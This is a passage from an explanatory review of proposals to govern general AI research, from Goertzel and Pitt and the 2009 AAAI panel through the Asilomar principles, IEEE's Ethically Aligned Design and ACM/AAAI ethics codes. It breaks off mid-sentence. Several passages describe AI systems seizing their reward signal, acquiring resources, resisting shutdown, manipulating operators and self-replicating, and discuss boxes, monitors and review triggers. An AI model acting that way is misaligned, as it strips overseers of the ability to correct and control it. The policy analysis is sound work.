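Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee a Friendly AI and looked for ways to make one more likely. They were building OpenCog, an open-source general AI project. The Singularity Institute helped fund the project in 2008, according to an essay by Ben Goertzel published by the IEET, a technology think tank.

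Most of their nine recommendations concern how to design an AGI or bring it up. Developers should give it a stable hierarchy of goals, for example, and teach it ethics through interaction suited to its stage of development. Three recommendations are about the pace of research:

- Keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement relatively slow, with a lot of human involvement.
- Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
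- Develop advanced AGI "sooner not later".

Goertzel and Pitt's list includes both building AGI early and keeping its self-improvement slow. They feared that, as technical infrastructure accumulated, people with little interest in ethics would be able to build AGI by brute force, so they wanted careful researchers to build it first and then slow down. Yudkowsky had argued similarly that more computing power makes it easier to build AI, but not to build a Friendly one.

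This only works if their progress does not help the careless researchers just as much, which is particularly hard to ensure in an open-source project. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists or others could copy the code. They still leaned towards openness, because they distrusted elites who claim to know what is best for everyone and because outsiders can find flaws in published software. They said they could not weigh these considerations rigorously.

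They also thought governments were unlikely to stop AGI. Their argument depended on an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public and policymakers that human-level AGI was near. Before that moment, a ban would have to distinguish AGI research from the AI already used in search engines and trading systems, and a recent workshop of a dozen experts had failed to agree on definitive tests. After it, AGI would seem too valuable to give up. Countries could also hide AGI research more easily than nuclear tests, so a ban might leave the work to governments that cared less about ethics.

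Defining what research to ban is still a serious problem. The argument that such research could be hidden is weaker now, because the most capable models depend on enormous data centres. Even if countries could monitor a ban, they would still have to agree to it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, was more willing to restrict research. He proposed limits on some general AI work and research review boards, which would fill a gap in ordinary ethics review. He also wrote with Joshua Fox on safety engineering for AGI.

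Yudkowsky had already given an argument against review boards. A board helps, he wrote, if at least one of the leading projects is less competent than the board, but that benefit has to outweigh the disruption to the others. His test leaves out motive, since a board might also stop a team that was in too much of a hurry, even if every member knew more than the board did.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) surveyed the existing proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, published in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*. They noted that many researchers expected AGI within 20 to 100 years.

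### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members were well-known AI researchers, including Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, and Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call to arms. AAAI asked them to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and to consider the value of research guidelines and of policies to constrain autonomous systems.

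The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, explain that they chose the site mainly because it is an excellent place for a reflective meeting, but also because biologists had met there in 1975. They saw the two situations as very different. The biologists had faced rapid developments and were in the middle of a moratorium, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

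The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Yet some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and estimate how likely its different forms were, which makes it hard to see how the panel could be confident that one was improbable.

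Slow progress was a fair reason to think that general AI was not close, but a weaker reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion. In the growth model dA/dt = cA^p, slow progress by human researchers suggests that the coefficient c is small, but it gives little evidence about the exponent p, on which an explosion depends.

The panel did support some precautions. It wanted research on verifying how complex systems behave, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also recommended developing defences against malware that could learn about its victims and act secretly, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack. The members were thus willing to prepare for a danger that had not appeared if they found it plausible.

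The chairs of the AAAI panel proposed no guidelines for research. One of the panel's three groups is called "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines" on AAAI's page, but "Pace, Concerns, Control" in the chairs' report. The report was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a book reprinted it three years later (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

### What became of the proposals

| Proposal | Whom or what it would restrict | Enforcer |
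|---|---|---|
| LaChat | Researchers trying to build a machine that is a person | None |
| Weld and Etzioni | Software agents, and researchers who release them | None |
| Yudkowsky | Developers of self-improving AI | None, only informal pressure |
| Hibbard | Organisations that build powerful AI | A government agency |
| Goertzel and Pitt | AGI developers, mainly through advice on design | None |
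| Yampolskiy | Researchers doing some kinds of general AI work | Research review boards |

Apparently no government, funder or professional society made any of these proposals binding before 2014. Goertzel and Pitt could follow their own advice at OpenCog, but many developers elsewhere may never have heard of Friendly AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had talked to some of these developers, said they weren't necessarily aware of these issues, in a phone call later edited for publication (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). This was one person's impression, but Tallinn was sympathetic to the Singularity Institute and had little reason to understate its influence.

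Disbelief probably mattered too. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the AAAI panel saw no great urgency and that many AI researchers thought the warnings, which came from outside the field, were alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of them had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. In 2014 Horvitz set out the plan for a much longer inquiry, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces back to the panel. The Asilomar AI Principles followed in 2017.

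## The Asilomar AI Principles and the IEEE chapter on general AI

In January 2017, eight years after the AAAI panel, another group of AI researchers met with economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles. A few weeks earlier IEEE, an engineering association with more than 400,000 members, had released a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), with a chapter on the safety of general AI. These were the first attempts by a broad part of the field to write rules for research on general AI. Most of the Asilomar principles are short, general statements, while the IEEE chapter recommends specific working practices.

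### Drafting by survey

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, organised the Asilomar meeting. Its staff first went through existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They turned the overlapping views into draft principles, surveyed the participants, and revised the list significantly before the meeting. There, small groups discussed the draft, added new principles and sometimes produced several versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version and kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported.

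This threshold makes it hard to agree on anything precise, because eleven people in a group of 100 can block a principle. Suppose a draft had required outside approval before anyone ran a self-improving system. Some participants might have preferred approval by the laboratory itself, others might have thought approval unnecessary, and any eleven of them could have blocked the requirement. All of them can support a call for "strict" measures, because each can imagine the measures they prefer.

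Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part, thought some vagueness was useful at that stage. Speaking to Gizmodo about the principle on beneficial intelligence, he said, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as how to make them faster. The molecular biologists of 1975 had all understood what it meant for a bacterium to escape. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said the exercise was harder for AI because the field had no cohesive identity.

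### Five principles for research

The first five principles, in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), are about research:

1. The goal should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence".
2. Investment in AI should come with funding for research on how to make it beneficial, including work on robustness, employment, law and values.
3. Researchers and policymakers should have a constructive exchange.
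4. Researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency.
5. Teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

Unlike the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, none of these describes an experiment that researchers should not do. The commentary *Research Principles* takes the first to mean that nobody should create raw intelligence for its own sake. A company that says it is building general AI to cure diseases would pass that test, and it is hard to think of one that would fail. The second sets no minimum for spending on safety research, so a developer that spends $1 billion on training and $1,000 on safety research has arguably complied.

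The fourth principle conflicts with the way many companies make money. *Research Principles* notes that a culture of transparency suits open-source projects but runs counter to trade secrets, and says the tension is likely to grow when several teams are close to a breakthrough. Aguirre hoped that the benefits of taking part in the Partnership on AI, a group in which companies could cooperate, would outweigh the competitive disadvantage of sharing information.

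The fifth, race avoidance, matters most for general AI. Suppose two laboratories each want to test a new model for six months, but each fears that the other will test for only two and release first. If both promise six months and can check on each other, neither falls behind by being careful. The principle calls for this kind of cooperation but provides no way to check. It also relies on existing safety standards, but no formal ones bound the field in 2017, as Gizmodo pointed out. It includes no call to slow down. A separate principle calls for avoiding an "arms race", but only in lethal autonomous weapons.

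### Caution, risks and the common good

The last five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues. Principle 19, on "capability caution", says that because there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It restricts assumptions but does not require anyone to change an experiment. Read literally, it also covers the strong assumption that AI has no upper limit.

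Even this mild principle divided the people who signed it. Dan Weld, who had called for a safety law for software agents in 1994, said that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions, but the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He saw that idea as a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy, the early advocate of review boards, liked the principle and would have gone further. He argued that AI researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become as capable as possible, because they would still be in a very good position if they turned out to be wrong.

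Weld reads more into the principle than its wording supports, because the principle contains no date. Yampolskiy's argument works well for safety research, which costs fairly little compared with the damage a catastrophe would do. It is weaker as a case for restricting research, because researchers who plan for the worst case may give up useful systems that would never have become dangerous.

Principle 20 says that people should plan for advanced AI with the care and resources its importance warrants. Principle 21 says that risks, especially catastrophic and existential ones, call for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is usually the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If there is one chance in a thousand that AI kills all eight billion people, the expected impact is eight million deaths. If the chance is one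 in a million, it is 8,000 deaths. If Weld and Yampolskiy held these two estimates, both could follow principle 21 and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much effort it requires.

Principle 23, on the common good, would allow superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of everyone rather than one state or organisation. The wording is close to a norm the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the IEEE committee adopted Bostrom's version directly. The principle is a real restriction, at least on paper, because a developer who did not meet the condition would have to stop. But a company that expects large profits can say that everyone will benefit eventually, and the principle does not specify how widely an ideal must be shared. Lin said people at Asilomar talked a lot about aligning AI with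 human values but little about what those values are. He warned that a system perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible weapon.

### The principle on self-improvement

Principle 22 comes closest to a rule for the systems that worried Good, Yudkowsky and the nanotechnologists. It is one of only three principles that use the word "must", along with principle 21 and one on personal data. It is a single sentence, and nearly every phrase leaves something unspecified.

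The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement applies to AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate". It clearly covers a system built to rewrite its own code. But suppose a developer trains a model to fix bugs and then finds that it can also copy its own files to another machine and run them there. Nobody designed it to do that, so on a strict reading the principle does not apply. This gap is unfortunate because developers today often find out what a model can do only after training it. The word "recursively" narrows the principle further, since it excludes a program that adjusts one of its own settings once.

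The principle applies only if the system does this "in a manner that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Quality presumably goes with self-improvement and quantity with self-replication. The word "could" makes the norm preemptive, since it can apply before rapid growth begins. However, the principle does not define "rapid". A researcher who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible might sincerely believe that their laboratory's system is exempt, while a colleague who expects one might believe it is covered. The evidence to settle this might arrive only after the system has started improving itself.

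Under Principle 22, systems that meet these conditions "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principle does not specify the measures, which could include a computer with no network connection, a person who approves every change, Yudkowsky's counter, or only a weekly meeting. It has no equivalent of the NIH's containment levels and does not explain what a developer should do if the measures fail. It also does not prohibit recursive self-improvement, so a laboratory that aims for an intelligence explosion can sign it without giving up that aim.

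The sentence also leaves out who would apply the measures. The laboratory, its funders or a government could each do so, and they could disagree about what counts as strict. Gizmodo found no provision in the principles for enforcing or updating them, and no call for oversight by governments or other institutions.

Lin replied to this kind of complaint by arguing that norms can work without legal penalties. His example was the United States, which had not signed the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines but, he said, followed it anyway for fear of global condemnation. Landmines are an easier case, however, because everyone can recognise one, and a government that lays one knows what others will think. Other researchers would struggle to condemn a laboratory for measures that were too lax if they had never agreed on how strict measures should be, and they usually would not know what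 measures the laboratory had.

### A laboratory whose models write its code

Suppose a laboratory's models write most of its code, including the code for training the next model. An engineer reviews each change before the laboratory uses it. The next model is better at programming and writes most of the code for its own successor. Does the laboratory breach principle 22?

| Wording of the principle | A critic's reading | The laboratory's reading |
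|---|---|---|
| "designed to recursively self-improve" | The laboratory set up the whole process so that each model helps to build a better one | The staff improve the models and use the current one as a tool |
| "could lead to rapidly increasing quality" | Faster programming could speed up every later generation | Training runs, experiments and reviews take as long as before |
| "strict safety and control measures" | Busy engineers approve code they have barely read | No change takes effect without a person's approval |

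To show a breach, the critic has to be right in all three rows. The first depends mostly on what counts as the "AI system". A model that has finished training does not change when it writes code for its successor, so the model alone does not improve itself. The model, the staff and the training software together produce better versions of the model, but it would be odd to call a company with employees an AI system.

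The dispute in the second row is partly about arithmetic. Let f be the share of the time between one model and the next that is spent writing code, and suppose models write it s times faster than people did. The laboratory's overall pace then rises by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s). If f is one half and s is 10, the laboratory works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the pace would only double, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. It is unclear whether a doubling counts as "rapid". If models later took over experiments and reviews too, and so did the work that used to take 90 percent of the time, the maximum speedup would rise from two times to ten.

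Human review, the third row, can be strict or nearly worthless. An engineer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. That may be enough to check a spelling correction, but it's not much time to find a subtle flaw in training software. Principle 22 sets no minimum for review time, reviewers' expertise or the share of changes they should reject.

Reasonable people could therefore quote the principle accurately and still disagree about whether the laboratory breached it. In practice the laboratory's own reading would prevail, because no one else has the job of deciding. The other principles don't resolve the case either. If the laboratory cut its reviews short to keep up with a rival, that would look like the corner-cutting that principle 5 warns against, but there was no shared review standard for it to breach.

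### Signatures and a resolution in California

The principles have collected 5,720 signatures. By 2023 almost 1,800 of the signatories, less than a third, were AI researchers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) adds that research leaders at Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had also endorsed them. These people could have changed how their laboratories worked, but they signed as individuals and did not bind their employers.

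California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, with no votes against. Its resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), supports them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. It requires nothing of developers, and its only instruction is for the chief clerk of the Assembly to send copies to the resolution's author.

Five years later, a nearly identical resolution passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0. The last action in the bill history, Plural's *ACR 96* (2023), is its referral to the Senate's judiciary committee that August. The Assembly committee's analysis had noted that the principles were not legally binding and listed no registered support or opposition. Companies and campaigners usually take a position on bills that could help or harm them, so their silence suggests that nobody expected this one to change anything.

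Bill Hibbard, who had earlier called for an agency to regulate AI, criticised the principles within weeks of the meeting. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that they call for transparency only about why an AI system has caused harm and how it reached a judicial decision. He thought many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice. This is a good objection, because an explanation after the fact helps when people can correct a system's mistake but would be little help with a runaway system. If laboratories had to disclose what their most advanced systems were for and how they worked, outsiders could at least ask whether principle 22 applied.

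### What IEEE asked of research teams

More than a hundred experts contributed to *Ethically Aligned Design*, and one of its committees wrote seven pages on general AI and superintelligence. The committee called its proposals "candidate recommendations" and invited public comment. Like the Asilomar principles, the document was not binding, even on IEEE members, and organisations could choose whether to adopt any part of it.

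The committee started from the worry that small mistakes become more dangerous as systems become more capable. A system with a badly specified goal might try to take control of its own reward signal, or acquire resources and resist being switched off because these help with almost any goal. It therefore wanted teams to put significantly more effort into safety as capabilities grow, and to adopt a "safety mindset", which means looking for ways a system could go wrong before it does. It gave them five kinds of work to do:

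- research on known safety problems
- tools that let people understand and debug a system's reasoning
- secure environments for testing potentially unsafe systems
- systems that fail gracefully when something unexpected happens, such as a sudden gain in ability
- systems that let their operators shut them down or modify them, which researchers call corrigibility

The committee wanted this work to start early because safety may be difficult to add later. It gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but made it easy for programs to write beyond the space set aside for the text. Attackers still exploit this type of error decades later.

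The committee derived from this a standard it called "safe by design", which means that the system should be safe even without extra precautions if everything goes according to plan. A system with a strong incentive to manipulate its operators fails this standard even if it is locked in a box where it cannot do so. Boxes, monitors and tripwires are useful, but only as backups. Yudkowsky's counter would be one of these backups.

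The standard is more demanding than anything in the Asilomar principles, but applying it requires knowing what incentives a system has. The committee warned that systems produced by brute force might be quite difficult to align with their operators' interests, and advised teams to choose a development method that would avoid this. Frontier developers have since largely gone against this advice, relying mainly on very large training runs that produce models whose inner workings they only partly understand.

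Its most practical proposal was for review boards, for which it cited earlier work by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. Researchers tend to be optimistic about their own projects, so each organisation working on very capable systems should set up a board of impartial experts from different fields. The board should follow a project from the beginning. It should also settle in advance which events will trigger a special review, and the committee suggested three:

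- the system dramatically outperforms expectations
- it rapidly improves itself
- it resists correction or shutdown

Agreeing on triggers beforehand clearly improves on principle 22. A trigger depends on what a system does, so it doesn't matter whether anyone designed the system to do it. "Rapidly" is as vague here as in the Asilomar text, but the board and the laboratory have to define it before the project produces results they would be reluctant to give up. The laboratory whose models write its code might decide, for example, to require a special review if the time between models falls by half. It would then be easy to tell whether the trigger had been met, and a laboratory with no board would plainly not have followed the recommendation.

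However, the committee did not give the boards the power to stop a project. The boards would "support and oversee" researchers, and their members would be appointed by the organisation under review. The committee recommended boards partly because they protect companies from legal liability and damage to their reputation. A board with that purpose may be good at spotting embarrassing projects but less willing to halt a profitable one. The document said that Google DeepMind and a company called Lucid AI already had boards, but did not report any decision by either board.

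Another recommendation is that laboratories should share safety research freely but weigh the risks before publishing results that make systems more capable. A further one is that researchers who think their team is ignoring the best safety practices should be able to tell the wider research community "without fear of retribution". Protecting these researchers would have made the Asilomar Principles easier to enforce, because often only staff know what a laboratory does.

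IEEE also writes technical standards, which companies can adopt and auditors can use to check compliance, and it hoped to turn parts of *Ethically Aligned Design* into such standards. By December 2016 it had approved three standards projects, covering a process for handling ethical concerns during system design, the transparency of autonomous systems, and data privacy. The transparency project overlaps with the committee's call for systems that people can understand. None of the three specifically addressed general AI, review boards or triggers for self-improvement.

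### The wave of AI ethics documents

The Asilomar principles and *Ethically Aligned Design* came early in a rush to publish ethical guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents of ethical principles or guidelines, 88 percent of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the documents, while no African or South American country had issued one on its own.

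Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents into eleven principles. Five of these appeared in more than half of the documents:

| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

General AI and self-improvement are not among the eleven. The collection includes the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's charter and two later editions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, but it also includes a Finnish bank's commitments and guidelines for radiologists. The harms mentioned in the documents were mostly discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. That focus was reasonable for organisations using AI to assess loans or read X-rays in 2018, but it left rules for general AI to a small minority.

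The counts also overstate the agreement on the five principles. Organisations that favoured transparency disagreed on whether to disclose their source code, their data, the limits of their systems or only their use of AI. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority, who should enforce them, and how researchers could comply.

Thilo Hagendorff's review of 22 major guidelines, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, had similar results. He left out documents of purely national significance and most company policies. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 82 percent of the guidelines, accountability in 77 percent, and safety and cybersecurity in 73 percent. Human oversight and control, the theme closest to principle 22, appeared in 54 percent. General AI is not one of the eight themes in the summary. Only one of the 22 documents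 included notes on applying its principles technically, and those were brief.

Jobin and colleagues found that only one of 84 documents was specifically for researchers and three were for developers or designers. Another 24 were for people within the issuer's own sphere, such as a company's employees or a society's members. The issuers could in principle enforce these 24, since a company can dismiss an employee and a society can expel a member.

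## Professional codes and conference rules, and whether they change conduct

Unlike the organisers of Asilomar, professional societies, conferences and funders can penalise researchers who break their rules. The two most relevant societies are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which represents computing professionals in general, and AAAI, the AI society whose 2009 panel doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely.

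### The ACM and AAAI codes

ACM has had a code of ethics since 1972, and in 2018 it published the first new version since 1992. ACM's president explained the revision in Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*. Technologists in the 1970s and 1980s built systems that affected only particular places or circumstances, the president said, but later technologists' work could affect people in unintended and even unpredictable ways.

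AAAI adopted its own code in January 2019. It adapted the text from ACM's code, and in some passages it changed only "computing professionals" to "AI professionals".

Both codes include the provision most relevant to general AI. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reported that, in the ACM version, members should take "extraordinary" care to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems. Under the provision, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should either reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use or not deploy it.

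Unlike Asilomar's principle 22, this provision would apply to a self-replicating system even if nobody had designed it to copy itself, because the system's risks would be hard to predict. Under the provision, a developer who can't keep up with the reassessments should not deploy the system.

The provision restricts deployment but not training, so a laboratory could create a self-improving system and test it for a year without triggering the provision. It is also unclear whether use by the laboratory's own staff counts as deployment, and the EU's AI Act has the same problem.

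"Frequent" is also vague, because the right interval between reviews depends on how fast a system can change, and neither code gives a way to work that out. A monthly review might be fine for software that recommends films. But if a system copied itself and the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 128 after a week and about a billion after 30 days, given enough machines to run them.

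Neither code mentions self-replication or recursive self-improvement, but some of the general duties could cover them. Under AAAI's code, members should carefully analyse a system's "emergent properties", behaviours that arise from the system as a whole and that nobody programmed separately. They should report signs of risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. If members can predict that a system will cause harm, the best option may be not to build it.

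ACM's general duty to avoid harm can apply to systems that its drafters never imagined, whereas a list of forbidden experiments written in 1992 would probably have been useless by 2018. But a general duty is harder to enforce. Biologists could look up whether an experiment needed P3 or P4 containment, while a disciplinary committee would have to decide afterwards what a careful AI researcher would have done.

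AAAI's 2019 code was still in force in 2026. In June 2023, ACM's ethics committee began to explore the role of ACM's code in AI ethics, and its chair mentioned a presidential task force on the code the following year, according to Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*. In 2025, according to AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect in 2026* (2026), ACM's US policy committee called for clear responsibility and strong monitoring of AI agents, in a policy statement that did not amend the code.

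### What happens to members who break the rules

AAAI can suspend or expel a member who violates its code. Its Executive Council, or a committee the Council appoints, may review any report of a breach.

ACM has a more detailed procedure. Under the version in force in 2022, a complainant normally had 180 days from the alleged violation to file. The chair of the ethics committee then decided whether to pursue the complaint. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing with ACM or expulsion. If the accused member contested the finding, a penalty needed the votes of three quarters of ACM's governing Council, unless ACM offered a hearing before three Council members and the accused accepted. The ethics committee finished updating this policy in March 2024.

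ACM does use these powers. In June 2021 its Council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida, and ACM barred him from publishing with it until 2036. *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how he interfered with peer review at several conferences. He gave a student the names of the reviewers of the student's paper and their scores, and had the student draft favourable comments for reviewers to post. Investigators had dozens of messages as evidence.

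A complaint about research on general AI would be much harder to pursue. Li had broken the rules of conferences that ACM and IEEE ran, so the societies could hire investigators and question the people involved. They have no comparable access to an AI company's training runs. ACM's leaders could also decline a complaint if another organisation had "a more substantial interest" in it, as the AI company might well have. A flaw introduced during training may also take longer to appear than the 180-day limit allows.

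ACM's ethics committee would also struggle to do the work. In the year to June 2024 it had 21 members, four of them from industry, according to Wolf. They held dozens of meetings about complaints but had no budget for investigations.

The proceedings are normally confidential, and ACM commented publicly on Li's case only because the Council told it to. Confidentiality protects people who are falsely accused, but it also prevents members from learning from earlier decisions what "extraordinary" care involves. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, some people argue that ACM should disclose more of its findings because of its central role in computing.

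### An experiment with the ACM code

Most members will never face a disciplinary hearing, so a code has to work mainly by influencing their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether ACM's code does this.

Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version of it and gave them a link to the full text. They told the control group only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

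Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from questions that programmers had posted on an internet forum, about topics such as user data and honesty to customers, and the other four from an earlier study of corporate codes. Two of the 11 resembled well-known scandals. In one, the developer could write software that cheats on a test, as Volkswagen's engineers had done for its diesel cars. In the other, the developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home.

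| Choice | Group | Saw the code | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the cheating software | Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Write the cheating software | Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy the data | Students | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Copy the data | Professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the two students who had apparently skipped the background material.

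This is some evidence against a large effect, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. Among professionals, the share willing to write the cheating software was five percentage points higher with the code than without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 13 points lower to 24 points higher. A code that persuaded one developer in ten to refuse would be well worth having, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. In the scenario about copying data, almost every student made the safer choice anyway, so the code could do little to raise that share.

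The comparison also made a null result more likely, because the control group had heard that their employer valued ethics. The experiment therefore measured what the ACM text adds to a general appeal after one reading. It didn't measure the effect of training, of managers who refer to the code, or of a credible threat of expulsion. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did, and that real decisions usually have more than two options. None of the scenarios they describe involved general AI.

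Knowing about a scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case after the scenarios had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Such a lesson may also be harder to use in research on general AI, since nobody can yet point to a catastrophe caused by a runaway system.

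Several studies in business found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) reports that Mark Schwartz, in 57 interviews on business ethics, found that fewer than half of the codes influenced behaviour. Even on that estimate, some codes work, and it would be useful to know what they have in common.

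### Whether a code can guide AI researchers

In *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington* (Davey, 2017), Boddington, an Oxford philosopher who was working towards a code for AI researchers, says that professional codes assume people have adequate control over what they make. An engineer whose building collapses can't plead ignorance, because the profession expects engineers to calculate the load. But AI researchers often don't know why their systems behave as they do, so they can honestly say they did not foresee a failure, and better enforcement of a code would not change that.

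Boddington argued that researchers who can't guarantee control can at least be transparent about what they know, what they don't know and what the risks are. The ACM's provision on unpredictable systems goes further by making ignorance a reason not to deploy them. Similarly, a structural engineer who couldn't calculate a load would not be allowed to put up the building, even if they disclosed the uncertainty. Applied strictly, the ACM's standard might prohibit most large AI models, and the ACM is unlikely to apply it that way because its members build such models.

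Gogoll and colleagues argue that codes fail for a different reason: they list abstract values without saying how to apply them. Engineers can then pick whichever value supports what they already wanted to do, or decide by gut feeling and cite the code afterwards. Gogoll and colleagues propose instead that development teams deliberate about ethical questions as they work.

They also point out that others make the important choices before an engineer is involved. With a robot that cares for elderly people, for example, society decides whether such robots are acceptable, managers decide whether to build one, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. An engineer may then be able to choose a design that doesn't store video of the patient. If she notices a serious problem with the whole project, she should check whether her managers have overlooked it, but the decision is not hers.

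In work on self-improving AI, an engineer can decide how carefully to review code that a model has written, but executives decide whether models should write most of the code. This limit on engineers' control is a strong objection to relying on individual duties. It is a weaker objection to codes themselves, because AAAI's code also applies to leaders and gives them a greater responsibility to uphold it. Under that code, a member's own ethical judgement is also the final guide to whether to accept an assignment. If one person refuses, the work probably just moves to a colleague, but a whole team's refusal could delay it.

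Rob Reich, the political philosopher who compared AI science to a late-stage teenager, wanted a code, but he thought corporate codes did little good because one company's restraint does not stop bad practice elsewhere. In his Stanford HAI interview, he proposed that the most prominent AI scientists speak out for shared norms, as the biologist Jennifer Doudna had done for gene editing. Outside auditors should then hold companies to account. Before using a model, developers would have to show that the risk of bias was minimal, much as builders have to study a project's effect on the environment.

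Reich thought a researcher could build a model that predicts from a person's face whether they will commit a crime and suffer no professional consequences. He considered such work equivalent to phrenology. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recounts that researchers had pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper of this kind in 2020. That shows AI researchers can enforce a norm without a formal code when they know about a piece of work and agree that it is bad. Reich's wider point still holds, because losing one paper is much less serious than losing a career.

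### Reviews by conferences and funders

Springer's critics acted after the researchers had finished the work, and conferences have the same problem. Major AI conferences began to ask about ethics fairly late. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers for words such as "ethics", "privacy" and "unemployment". The average peaked at about 12 matches per 1,000 titles for the leading AI and robotics conferences and about 80 for computing journals. The gap is large, although titles are a crude measure and the list of words did not include "safety".

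In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. This made ethics a routine part of the work for researchers who might otherwise have ignored it. ICLR, another leading conference, introduced a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported the NeurIPS requirement for impact statements but warned that the statement could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. It wanted researchers to consider a project's impact before they began, whereas conference reviewers see the paper only at the end. If a team spent six months building an agent that improves its own code and wrote the impact statement on the night of the deadline, alarmed reviewers could reject the paper, but the team would still have the agent.

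NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021 and later adopted a code of ethics. A checklist is easier to enforce, because reviewers can spot missing answers and check the others against the paper. It may also encourage less thought, since researchers can simply tick a box. Neither format sets a limit on acceptable risk, and reviewers need one before they can reject a well-executed paper for being dangerous. Plagiarism is much easier to judge. Under AAAI's *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024), the society will immediately remove any paper that breaches its standards, and plagiarism is the first breach listed.

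The Montreal institute proposed several ways to make conference review stricter:

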